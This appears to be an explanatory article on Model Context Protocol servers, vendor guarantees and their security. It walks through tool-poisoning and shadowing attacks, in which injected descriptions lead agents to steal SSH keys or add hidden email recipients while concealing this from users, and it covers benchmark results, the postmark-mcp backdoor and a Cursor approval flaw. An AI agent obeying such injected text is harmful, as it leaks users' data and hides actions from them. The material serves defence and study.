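# What vendors of Model Context Protocol servers and connectors can guarantee, and who checks them

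## What is an MCP server, and who supplies it?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024, and ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and many other products have since adopted it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI agent through this protocol. A tool might look up the weather, search a company's files or delete a code repository. A server's vendor is the person or organisation that publishes or operates it. A server that an AI product offers to its users as a ready-made integration is usually called a connector.

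Before MCP, developers had to write a separate integration for each data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) gave this as the reason for a common standard. The standard lets an assistant use a tool from a vendor the assistant's maker has never dealt with, but the vendor's text then goes into the model's context, which is the text the model uses to work out its next words and actions.

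### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application that the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The host creates a separate client for each server it connects to. Each client is a component that uses the protocol to communicate with only that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of Visual Studio Code, which creates one client to connect to a server from Sentry, a company that sells error-monitoring software, and then a second client to connect to a server that reads and writes files.

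The file server in this example is local. The host starts it as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. Sentry's server runs remotely on Sentry's platform, communicates with clients over HTTP and typically serves many of them at once.

The model does not use the protocol directly. The host sits between the model and the servers, and MCP leaves it to the host how to use the model and what to do with the text that servers supply. The official Model Context Protocol architecture page also makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining consent, and it includes a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, the protocol cannot itself enforce its security principles, so the people who build hosts have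 to.

### One request from start to finish

Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the specification page that defines how tools work, uses a weather lookup as its example. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its tool definitions, which the vendor wrote. The example has one tool, named `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location". Its input schema, which formally defines the parameters the tool accepts, lists a single required parameter, a location, described as "City name or zip code".

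The host then collects the definitions from all connected servers into a single registry available to the model. If the user has also connected a mail server and a file server, the model may process text from three vendors before the user has asked for anything. Some hosts with many servers load definitions only as needed, but hosts ordinarily load them all, and a definition affects the model even if the model never calls the tool.

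The user then asks about the weather in New York. The model reads the question alongside the definitions, picks `get_weather` and produces a call with "New York" as the location. The context now holds the host's instructions, the vendors' definitions, the user's question and the model's output. The host may then show the call to the user for approval. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it doesn't prescribe how.

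The client sends the call to the server as a `tools/call` request containing the tool's name, its arguments and some metadata, such as the protocol version. The server doesn't receive the rest of the conversation, but the model fills in the arguments, and whatever it puts there goes to the vendor. For this reason, the specification advises clients to show users the inputs before sending them.

The server returns a short text, "72°F and partly cloudy." According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host passes this result to the model as part of the conversation, and the model writes its answer. The server's vendor did not necessarily write the text. A weather service relays readings from other people's stations, and a mail server relays whatever anyone sends.

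Error messages from failed calls take the same route. If a travel tool rejects a date because it is in the past, the client should give the error message to the model so the model can correct the date and try again. A server can also reply that it needs more information from the user, such as a GitHub username, before it can finish. The server supplies the wording of the form that requests it, so the vendor's text also reaches the user.

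Since November 2026, vendors have been able to supply skills alongside tools through their MCP servers, in a public beta that Anthropic announced in *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026). A skill is a set of written instructions for a kind of work, such as the steps for redesigning an online shop. According to 凤凰网's *Claude的MCP迎来升级* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude loads a skill only when it needs it, and skills update with the server, without the user having to install them separately.

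### Prompt injection

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This sequence includes the host's instructions, the user's question, the tool definitions and the tools' results. A host can mark where each part begins and where it came from, and developers train models to give the user's wishes more weight than a tool's output. But the marks are themselves tokens, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces. As a result, a model can sometimes follow text from an outside party as if it were an instruction from the user, which is called prompt injection.

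Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers would type commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because the same network processes the instructions and the data and computes its next token from both.

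It is also unclear what a perfect separation would look like, because tools depend on steering the model a little. "City name or zip code" is an instruction for filling in a field, an error message about a date is meant to change what the model does next, and a skill consists entirely of instructions. A model that ignored all direction from servers could not use them, so it has to judge which directions belong to the user's task. An attacker can write text that appears to belong to that task. Training and filtering make this harder, but they do not guarantee that any given text will fail. When the injected text is in a tool definition, the attack is called tool poisoning.

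### Who supplies servers, and what they control

Many vendors are companies that supply a server for their own product. Figma and Zoom run servers for their design and meeting software, and Blender Lab publishes an official server for the 3D program Blender. Such a company controls the tool definitions, the server's code and the service behind them, so it is in the best position to make promises. But the tools also return documents, messages and comments that customers keep in the service, and the company does not write those.

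Other vendors wrap a service that belongs to someone else. At MCP's launch, Anthropic released ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which Ben Schoepke built a server for the music program Ableton Live so that he could make music by voice while looking after a baby. The author of a wrapper controls its definitions and the code that translates the agent's calls into the service's own commands. The service's owner can change or withdraw those commands without consulting the author, and may not know that the wrapper exists. A product's name on a server is therefore weak evidence that the product's maker was involved in it.

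The open-source author of a local package controls the source code and decides when to release a new version. Users run a copy on their own machines. They, or somebody they trust, can read the code first, and the copy stays the same until they update it or a launch command fetches a newer release. However, the program runs with whatever rights the user's machine grants it. The specification treats tools as arbitrary code execution, meaning that a tool can in principle do anything a program can.

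The operator of a remote server has the most control. Users cannot see the server's code or when it changes, and the operator can alter its definitions, behaviour and results between calls. A remote server cannot open files on the user's machine by itself, but it receives whatever the model sends. It can also act on any account the user has connected to it, usually through OAuth, a standard for granting one service limited access to another.

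One server often has several of these parties behind it. Sentry both makes its product and operates the remote server, but elsewhere an independent programmer may write a wrapper for a company's service while a third firm hosts it. Some firms sell hosting as a business. Enrico Toniato, chief technology officer of one such firm, Manufact, said in a comment for the July release post from Model Context Protocol (2026) that its platform has thousands of MCP servers. When the author, operator and service owner are different parties, each can vouch only for its own part.

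### From the launch to the 2026-07-28 revision

David Soria Parra proposed the protocol inside Anthropic in the summer of 2024 and built it with Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024. On 9 December 2025, the company donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had set up. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement, the foundation's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while the protocol's maintainers keep control of its technical direction. The announcement does not list inspecting individual servers among the board's tasks.

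The specification appears in dated revisions. The date is the last day on which the maintainers made a change that breaks compatibility with earlier versions, as the Model Context Protocol versioning page explains. There have been five, and Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions* summarises what each one brought:

| Revision | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | First version |
| 2025-03-26 | Streamable HTTP, the present transport for remote servers; authorization through OAuth 2.1; tool annotations |
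| 2025-06-18 | Elicitation (a server's requests for input from the user); structured tool output |
| 2025-11-25 | Elicitation through a web link; tools within sampling, a feature that lets servers request text from the host's model |
| 2026-07-28 | Stateless operation: no opening handshake, and the protocol version travels with every request |

Under the older revisions, client and server opened a session with a handshake and relied on that session for later requests. Now each request carries everything needed to process it, so an operator can spread requests over many machines that don't share a record of earlier ones. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists sampling as deprecated, though it will keep working for at least a year. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the maintainers have since decided on two releases a year and aim to publish the next on 30 March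 2027.

Use of MCP has grown quickly. When the protocol moved to the foundation, the project counted over 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. Downloads are a loose measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same library repeatedly. Tool calls are a closer measure, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level.

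Counts of MCP servers vary by source. Claude's directory, a selected catalogue with its own rules for admission, listed over 950 in July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A third-party tally, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, had 78,140 listings on 5 December 2026, nearly all of them from the official registry, an open catalogue from which other catalogues draw. AgentMarketIndex could measure installations for fewer than a third of these listings, and ten listings accounted for about 65% of the installations it measured. The tally is rough and omits remote servers that have no package to download, but it suggests that there are a few heavily used servers and a great many others that hardly anybody has looked at.

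### Four things a guarantee may be about

A vendor who calls a server "secure" could mean any of four things, and the evidence for each is different.

Users need to know who published a server, but the protocol gives them little help. A server reports its own name, and according to the specification, these names are not guaranteed to be unique and clients should not rely on them to tell servers apart. Proof of identity has to come from outside the exchange, for example from control of a web domain or from a signature. If the server is a wrapper around another service, users also need to know whether that service's owner endorses it.

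Integrity means that the server has not changed since somebody approved it. The specification allows a server's set of tools to change. Servers that support change notices should send one when this happens, but only subscribed clients receive it, and it comes from the server itself. Guaranteeing integrity therefore requires an independent record of the server as it was when approved.

A local server can have access to files and network connections on the user's machine, and a remote one to connected accounts. Vendors can attach annotations to their tools, such as a label for tools that only read and never write. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on annotations, all annotations are hints, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A "read-only" label is therefore a claim by the vendor. If the server has a read-only credential, however,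 the service behind it can refuse writes regardless of the label.

The last is content, meaning whether the definitions, results, error messages and skills contain text that would make the model act against the user's wishes. This is the hardest of the four for a vendor to promise, because the vendor does not write everything the server returns.

A guarantee of one kind does not imply the others. Suppose the weather vendor has proved its identity, has changed nothing since approval and holds a credential that can only read forecasts. Its tool also returns storm reports from members of the public, and one of these contains an instruction to forward the user's mail. The model may follow that instruction using another vendor's mail tool, even though the weather vendor has met its guarantees on identity, integrity and access.

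## How can a tool description take control of an agent?

In the last example, the storm report reached the model only after the agent had called the weather tool. With tool poisoning, a malicious vendor can reach the model earlier, through the tool definitions that the host usually loads in advance. The attacker only needs the user to connect the server, and doesn't have to find a fault in the host's code or break into the user's machine.

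### From the definition to the harmful call

Suppose a user has connected a mail server from a well-known company and a weather server from an unknown author. The client requests the weather server's list of tools, which contains only `get_weather`. The tool's description starts with an ordinary sentence about forecasts, followed by a rule that every outgoing email must include a certain extra recipient, supposedly for technical reasons.

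The host puts this description into the model's context beside the mail server's definitions. Later, the user asks the agent to email a contract to a colleague. The model uses the definitions in its context to determine how to send the email, treats the rule as part of how mail works on this system, and adds the extra recipient to its call. The request is well-formed and comes from a client with the right credentials, so the mail server sends the contract to both addresses.

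The model never called `get_weather`, but reading the tool's description was enough for the attack to work. A host that required approval for each call to the new server would not have stopped it, because the harmful call went to the mail server, whose calls the user may have allowed without approval.

Other fields can carry the same kind of text. A tool's input schema contains a description of each parameter, and the protocol doesn't restrict what a vendor writes there, according to *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). The model also reads the tool's name and, after a failed call, the error message, where an instruction looks natural. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) tried eight techniques across descriptions, schemas, names, error messages and later changes to a definition.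 All eight delivered the attacker's text to the model's context with each of three independently written server libraries. An approval screen may not show everything the model receives, because the protocol doesn't require it to.

### The first demonstrations

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) coined the term "tool poisoning". The company, which makes security software for agents, ran two experiments with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent.

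In the first, the researchers connected Cursor to their own server, which offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool also took a free-text parameter that addition doesn't need. The tool's description contained instructions to read two private files, put their contents into that parameter and not tell the user. One file was an SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. The other was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often holds the credentials for those servers. The agent read both files and sent their contents to the researchers' server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a simplified summary, and even the expanded view left out the key.

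In the second experiment, the researchers connected the agent to two servers, a trusted one that could send email and a malicious one that again offered only addition. The description of the addition tool contained a false rule about the email tool. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address instead. The agent mentioned that address only in the call's arguments. Invariant Labs uses the term "shadowing" for cases where text from one server changes how the model uses a tool from another.

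These demonstrations covered a single product, didn't count how often the attack failed, and came from a company that sells a remedy. Others soon repeated them. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a nearly identical addition tool and three other attacks on seven hosts in November 2025 (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*). Five of the seven did not check tool definitions before passing them to the model. Some dialogs showed the stolen text only if the user scrolled right, and people who approve many calls a day tend to stop looking.

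Results varied between hosts, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. Their test can't quite establish this. Most of the hosts ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow ran Claude Opus 4 and Cursor used several models by default, so the models may explain some of the differences between hosts.

### MCPTox, the 2025 benchmark

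Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, were the first to measure tool poisoning on a large scale. They built 1,348 test cases from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, using language models to draft the attacks and checking each by hand. Each case combined a harmless user request with one poisoned tool definition, placed among the server's real tools. The researchers recorded which tool call the model being tested produced. An attack succeeded if the model used a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted.

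Across 20 model settings the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The rate depended on what the poisoned definition was meant to achieve:

| Design of the attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| The user asks for what the poisoned tool offers, such as the time, and the description demands another action first | 36.7% |
| The poisoned tool poses as a background check that must precede some other action | 26.7% |
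| The description changes one argument of a legitimate call, such as an email's recipient | 46.7% |

The last design probably works best because the call still matches the user's request. The agent sends an email, as the user wanted, and only the address is wrong.

Models hardly ever recognised the attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the extra text. In 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The attacker had still influenced the agent in these cases, but Wang and colleagues counted the attacks as failed because a call to the poisoned tool is easier to notice.

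According to Wang and colleagues, an effective poisoned description needs a condition for when to act, the action itself and a plausible reason. They took attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, and moved them unchanged into tool descriptions. These attacks contained only an action, and against the small model Qwen3-8b with its reasoning mode switched on, they succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the attacks written for MCPTox. A tool's result is the newest text in the context and plainly concerns the task at hand, whereas a description is one of many that the model read earlier, so it has to include a reason why it matters now.

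More capable models were often easier to attack. With reasoning switched off, the attack success rate for Qwen3-8b was only 14.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute the greater vulnerability of capable models to their following instructions more carefully, including the attacker's. On that evidence, one might have expected tool poisoning to get worse as AI improved.

### What has improved since

Some models have since become much better at resisting known attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models on 22–24 July 2026. They gave each agent a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server with poisoned definitions, and a folder containing a planted secret. They ran 45 attack scenarios through eleven frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and also through OpenAI's programming interface without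 a framework. A logging server stood in for the attacker and recorded whether any data actually left the machine.

The overall success rate was 22.9%, and it varied enormously by model:

| Model | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
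| Mistral Large 2 | 114 of 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

The 2,113 attacks counted as successful varied in how much harm they did. In 255 of them, the planted secret reached the logging server, and in another 487, a request reached the server without the secret. The remaining 1,371 were counted because the agent sent a tool call, often to a dummy tool that only recorded the call.

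Anthropic's models show the clearest progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 fell for 14.5% and 12.5% of the attacks, while the newer Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all stayed below 2% on the same scenarios. Opus 4.8 also refused explicitly 223 times, citing the poisoned description, which almost no model did in MCPTox. But newer models aren't always safer. Mistral Large 3 fell for attacks twice as often as its predecessor. In four of the ten attacks that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

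It is harder to tell how much of the improvement since 2025 is real. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time in the 2026 test. The way the model was hosted may have changed, but a gap that large mostly suggests that the two benchmarks differ in how difficult their attacks are and in what they count as success. Comparisons within one benchmark are therefore much safer than comparisons between the two.

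The low rates also apply only to familiar attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built their scenarios from published techniques, and they acknowledge that some models may have been trained on similar ones. They did not adapt the wording to each model, which a patient attacker could do before publishing a server. If the server had thousands of users, even a very low success rate would leave some victims.

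Ordinary poisoned descriptions succeeded in 27.2% of trials, and a description that switched into Chinese or German and presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded in 66.0%. A poisoned annotation succeeded in 24.3%, though that figure comes from a single scenario. Text in invisible characters never succeeded in 209 trials, even though the models received it. Delivery to the context, which Rashidi measured, is therefore necessary for an attack to succeed, but not sufficient.

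*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares model generations in a related setting, where web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser. Several attacks based on persuasive descriptions succeeded 13 to 18 percentage points less often against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash than against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two attacks still succeeded in 94% and 100% of cases on average. They exploited the way pages register tools, a weakness that better reading of descriptions doesn't fix.

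### Who stops a poisoned definition on its way to the model?

Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of eleven agent frameworks and found that each one passes tool descriptions to the model without checking their content. Nine of the twelve configurations, including the one with no framework, had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%.

The exceptions were accidental. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name, and 14 of the scenarios copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2's rate was 4.6% because its tool executor rarely completed the call that would have sent data out. In smolagents, which presents tools to the model as code, the rate rose to 34.4%.

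Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit answered a report about changed definitions by pointing to the host's review of tool calls. LangChain replied that its library should pass on whatever the server supplies. Microsoft noted that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet a server as they would any other outside service, but agreed to explain this better in its documentation.

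These answers make sense for a company that connects its agent to servers it wrote itself, but they offer little to someone who found a server in a catalogue, who has no earlier check to rely on. For now the main protection is the model's training, and the server's vendor usually cannot control which model a user runs.

### How common is it?

Huang and colleagues rated the severity of tool poisoning at 46.5 out of 50. The score reflects how easy the attack is and how much damage it could do, not how often attackers use it. Surveys of public catalogues have found very little tool poisoning.

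*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined 67,057 servers in six registries and found 18 with suspicious tool descriptions. On inspection, most of these turned out to be demonstrations, including one built to teach people about insecure servers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, detected no overt poisoning in 14,353 servers from the official registry. An earlier survey by Hasan and colleagues found a higher rate, with tool poisoning in 5.5% of the servers it scanned for it. But that scan covered a random sample of only 83 servers, so the percentage amounts to four or five of them. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) treats the result as a sign that the problem exists and doesn't claim a precise rate. Shen and colleagues also mention user reports of poisoned descriptions in two catalogues,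 Smithery and Glama.

The danger is real, and the surveys could have missed attacks because they searched for recognisable wording. *A First Look*, for example, looked for variations on "ignore previous instructions" and labels that demand attention. Attackers hardly need such phrases. When Wang and colleagues added them to their attacks, average success rose by only 2.0% and 2.6%. A false rule worded like a company policy works without them, and Kraishan acknowledges that the detector would have missed disguised instructions.

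*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) explains that an entry in the official registry includes a blurb of at most 100 characters. The entry doesn't include the definitions that the model will read, so researchers have to recover those from public source code or request them from a running server. The first method misses remote servers whose code is private. The second shows only what the server sent to that client on that day, and an operator could send a different definition to one chosen customer. Someone who wants to attack a particular company may not list the server anywhere.

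The evidence therefore doesn't support calling tool poisoning the main danger in practice. A server picked at random from a public catalogue is unlikely to have an openly malicious description. The number of carefully disguised or targeted descriptions is unknown, though, and one would be enough to do harm if the agent has access to private files or company mail.

### Interference without an attacker

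Honest vendors can cause milder versions of the same problem. Five of the suspicious servers in *A First Look* seemed harmless, but their descriptions included instructions for the model to call other tools. For example, the description of a tool for listing emails included an emphatic note about using a second tool to clear messages from the inbox. The tool's author presumably had a particular workflow in mind, but another user may have a different workflow, or a tool with the same name from another vendor.

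Shared tool names can cause errors even when the model chooses correctly. *A First Look* describes a test in which Cursor was connected to two servers that each had a tool called `send_email`. The model picked one and Cursor ran the other. Cursor's developers acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue.

A tool's description can also influence whether the model chooses that tool over others. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) includes a small experiment with a router, a model that draws up a shortlist of tools for the agent. When a malicious tool's description included a demand that the router select it for every task, the router shortlisted it in 39 of 39 tasks. With two milder wordings, the router never shortlisted it. A vendor that merely wants its product used more also has an incentive to write such a demand.

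### Writing descriptions that leave other tools alone

A vendor has full control over its own definitions, so it can make firm promises about them. The safest description states what the tool does and leaves decisions about the task to the user and the model. Often the vendor can replace an instruction with a fact that is just as useful:

| Instruction | Fact |
|---|---|
| "Always use this tool for questions about weather." | "Returns current temperature and conditions for one location." |
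| "After listing messages, mark them as handled." | "Lists messages. Does not change them." |
| "For large files, use the other reading tool instead." | "Reads text files of up to 1 MB." |

A description should never mention another vendor's tools, because the vendor can't know which servers a user has connected and the mention looks exactly like shadowing. References to the vendor's own tools are sometimes helpful, but scanners can mistake them for attacks. Of the nine harmless descriptions that Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner wrongly flagged, six had only named a related tool.

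Short descriptions are easier for people to review, but they should still include warnings, such as that a tool deletes files permanently or sends data to another company. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 1,856 tools. Only 7.00% of the tool descriptions contained any security information, as did 1.83% of the descriptions of individual parameters.

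The rest of the definition needs the same care. Distinctive tool names prevent mix-ups like the one in Cursor. Each parameter should have a purpose that a reviewer can recognise, because the attack in Invariant Labs' first experiment sent stolen files out through a text field that an addition tool didn't need. An error message should state the mistake and the accepted values, without directing the model to another task.

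Finally, the vendor should publish the complete tool definitions, including schemas and annotations, where anyone can read them without connecting to the server. The registry holds so little that outsiders have no other way to review what the model will receive and compare it with what the server returns.

None of this protects a vendor's tool from other servers connected to the same agent. In Invariant Labs' second experiment, the email server's own description contained no malicious instructions, but the server still delivered the user's mail to the attacker. Its vendor saw only a valid request. The host had both servers' definitions and could have isolated the servers from each other, or shown the user the changed recipient before sending.

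## What happens when a server changes after approval?

A reviewer who reads a published tool definition learns what the model would receive that day. The vendor can change the server later, and users usually want updates, which add features and fix faults. A change made after a user or reviewer has accepted a server is a post-approval change, and security researchers call a malicious one a rug pull.

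### Five kinds of change

A company that has approved the weather server from the earlier examples could later face any of these changes:

| What changes | Example | What the client can observe |
|---|---|---|
| The tool definition | The description gains a new rule | The new text, which it can compare with a saved copy |
| The code behind the same definition | `get_weather` starts passing locations to an advertiser | New files or a new version number if the server is local; nothing if it is remote |
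| A dependency (a library that the server's code uses) | The library's author releases a faulty or malicious version | Changed files if the server is local, though its own version number may stay the same; nothing if it is remote |
| The remote address | The registry entry points to a different host | The new address, if the client looks it up again; nothing if the old address now leads to another machine |
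| The owner | The author sells the project, or a thief takes over the author's account | Nothing through the protocol |

A client that kept the old definition can therefore detect a new one fairly easily. It is much less likely to detect a change in what a remote server does, and the version number that the server reports is weak evidence of whether its behavior has changed. *ProbeID* (2026) replayed the same tool calls against 16 servers over 77 days. No server's recorded version changed, but seven tools behaved differently by the end. Some of those differences may come from new data rather than new code, and an outsider can't always tell which. An eighth tool, which lists the folders that a file server may open, gave different answers only because the researchers' own machine had changed.

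### How the specification handles change

A server's set of tools can change over time, and under the 2026-07-28 revision it can also depend on the caller's authorization. For example, a server can hide its tool for deleting files from an employee who can only read them. But according to the Model Context Protocol page on tools, the set must not differ from one connection to another or change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. This restriction is new, according to the protocol's list of changes.

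Two callers with the same rights should now get the same tool list at the same moment, which helps reviewers compare copies. The rule is hard to enforce because a list the server altered for one client looks like one that changed over time. Lists can also vary with a caller's authorization, so a reviewer who tests a server with a trial account may never see the tools that administrators get.

With each list, the server must state how long, in milliseconds, the client may treat it as fresh and whether different users may share the cached copy. The specification's example uses 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) explains that this number is only a hint and that the server may change its tools before the time is up. After that, the client should fetch the list again when it next needs it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the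 official Python software kit sets the time to zero unless the vendor chooses otherwise, and its client never keeps a list for more than 24 hours.

McCaffrey (2026) proposed these rules in *TTL for List Results*, mainly to spare clients needless requests and long-lived connections. But a long cache time also delays changes, and it delays a malicious definition and the vendor's correction equally. McCaffrey sees minimal risk from a server that sets an excessive time, because clients can ignore the hint. A cached list could in principle serve as a record of what the server offered earlier, but the caching rules don't tell the client to compare the old list with the new one, and the Python kit simply replaces the old list.

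A client that wants to learn of changes sooner can subscribe to the server's change notices. Under the specification, servers "should" send these notices, which means they may leave them out for good reason. A notice doesn't include the change, so the client has to fetch the new list. According to the Model Context Protocol page on subscriptions, a client that loses its connection to a local server has to subscribe again because the server keeps no record of earlier subscriptions.

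Hosts don't always act on the notices. In *MCP*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, one user reported that Cursor's command-line version and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code both ignored them until the session restarted. The participants wanted hosts to pick up changes faster so that a server could, for example, offer only a login tool until the user logs in, or add tools that suit the current project. Ignoring the notices offers little protection, since the host loads the new list at the next restart.

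None of these rules requires the host to get the user's consent again when a server changes. A dialog that asks the user to approve one call doesn't reveal that the tool's description has changed. The user consents to the server itself at installation. For one-click installation of local servers, the Model Context Protocol proposal SEP-1024 requires the client to show the exact command it will run and wait for the user's explicit approval.

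The first approval of a server tends to cover whatever the server supplies later, including updated skills. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most clients didn't ask for approval again when a tool's description changed.

### The postmark-mcp backdoor

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server in real use. The package, `postmark-mcp`, let an agent send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. A software engineer had published it on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Koi, the engineer had copied the code from Postmark's repository, and the first fifteen versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address on the engineer's domain.

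Postmark's *Security Alert* states that the company had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. Users who trusted `postmark-mcp` were therefore wrong from the start about who published it, and the later change exploited that trust.

The model called an email tool with the recipient, subject and text that the user wanted, and the server's code then added the hidden recipient. The attack involved no prompt injection, and the tool's definition didn't have to change. A model that resisted every poisoned description would therefore still have made the call, and a user who checked the arguments before approving it would have found nothing wrong.

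It is unclear how many people the backdoor affected. Koi estimated that it stole 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that about 300 organisations were actively using the package. Koi acknowledges that this is guesswork. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, and dates the first upload to 15 September and the backdoored version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the package had only two days to win users' trust, not the months that Koi describes.

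Koi published its report eight days after the backdoored release, on 25 September according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. A day later the package had an entry in OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious software (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch. But that didn't remove it from users' machines, where it would keep sending blind copies of emails until each user uninstalled it.

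An official package can turn malicious too. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three malicious versions of the MCP server package from Postman, a company unrelated to Postmark that makes software for testing web services. The November 2025 record links to reports on Shai-Hulud, a supply-chain attack that also compromised packages from Zapier and other well-known publishers. Users of `postmark-mcp` could have found out that Postmark hadn't published it, but checking the publisher wouldn't have warned Postman's users, because the package was Postman's own.

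### A Cursor approval that covered only a name

A host can ask for approval without tying it to the command that starts the server. A project in Cursor can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers and the commands that start them. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that this approval depended only on the entry's name.

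In a demonstration by three researchers at the security company Check Point, an attacker added an entry with a harmless command to a shared project and waited for a colleague to approve it. The attacker then replaced the command with one that gave remote access to the colleague's machine. Every time the colleague opened the project, Cursor ran the new command without asking.

The attacker needed some access beforehand, which could be permission to change the shared repository or the ability to write files on the victim's machine, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the official record of the flaw. The flaw affected Cursor up to version 1.2.4.

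Check Point reported the vulnerability on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fixed version, 1.3, on 29 July. The release notes didn't specifically mention the vulnerability, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any edit to an entry, even an added space, now brought back the approval dialog.

The fix covers changes to the command but not to the program it starts. If the configuration tells Cursor to run the latest release of a package, that text stays the same when a new release comes out, so the user doesn't see a new prompt. A user with the fixed version of Cursor could have received the `postmark-mcp` backdoor this way.

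### How often do servers change?

Kraishan measured change across the whole official registry, using an August 2026 copy with 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% changed the short registry description, packages or remote addresses they advertised.

Of the 8,900 servers, 40.6% had at least one silent change, which Kraishan defines as a change in meaning or destination that leaves the identifiers the same. These changes are usually less sinister than they sound, because every rewritten description counts as silent, and 36.4% of the servers had one. Even correcting a typo in the registry's short description counts.

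The remote addresses of 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host while the servers kept their names in the registry. The protocol doesn't notify clients that have already installed such a server. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. A few servers have very many versions, one of them 1,159, but the share of servers that moved hosts hardly changed when Kraishan counted at most 20 version changes per server.

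Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and the median gap between changed versions was one day. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed that day. This conclusion is too strong, because the registry records when versions appeared, not when anyone installed them. If a vendor publishes a server and corrects its entry later that day, that also counts as a change after zero days.

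The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so a vendor could rewrite all of them without changing any of these figures. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring such changes, using servers published on npm or hosted by the catalogue Smithery. In the latest versions of those servers, vendors had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

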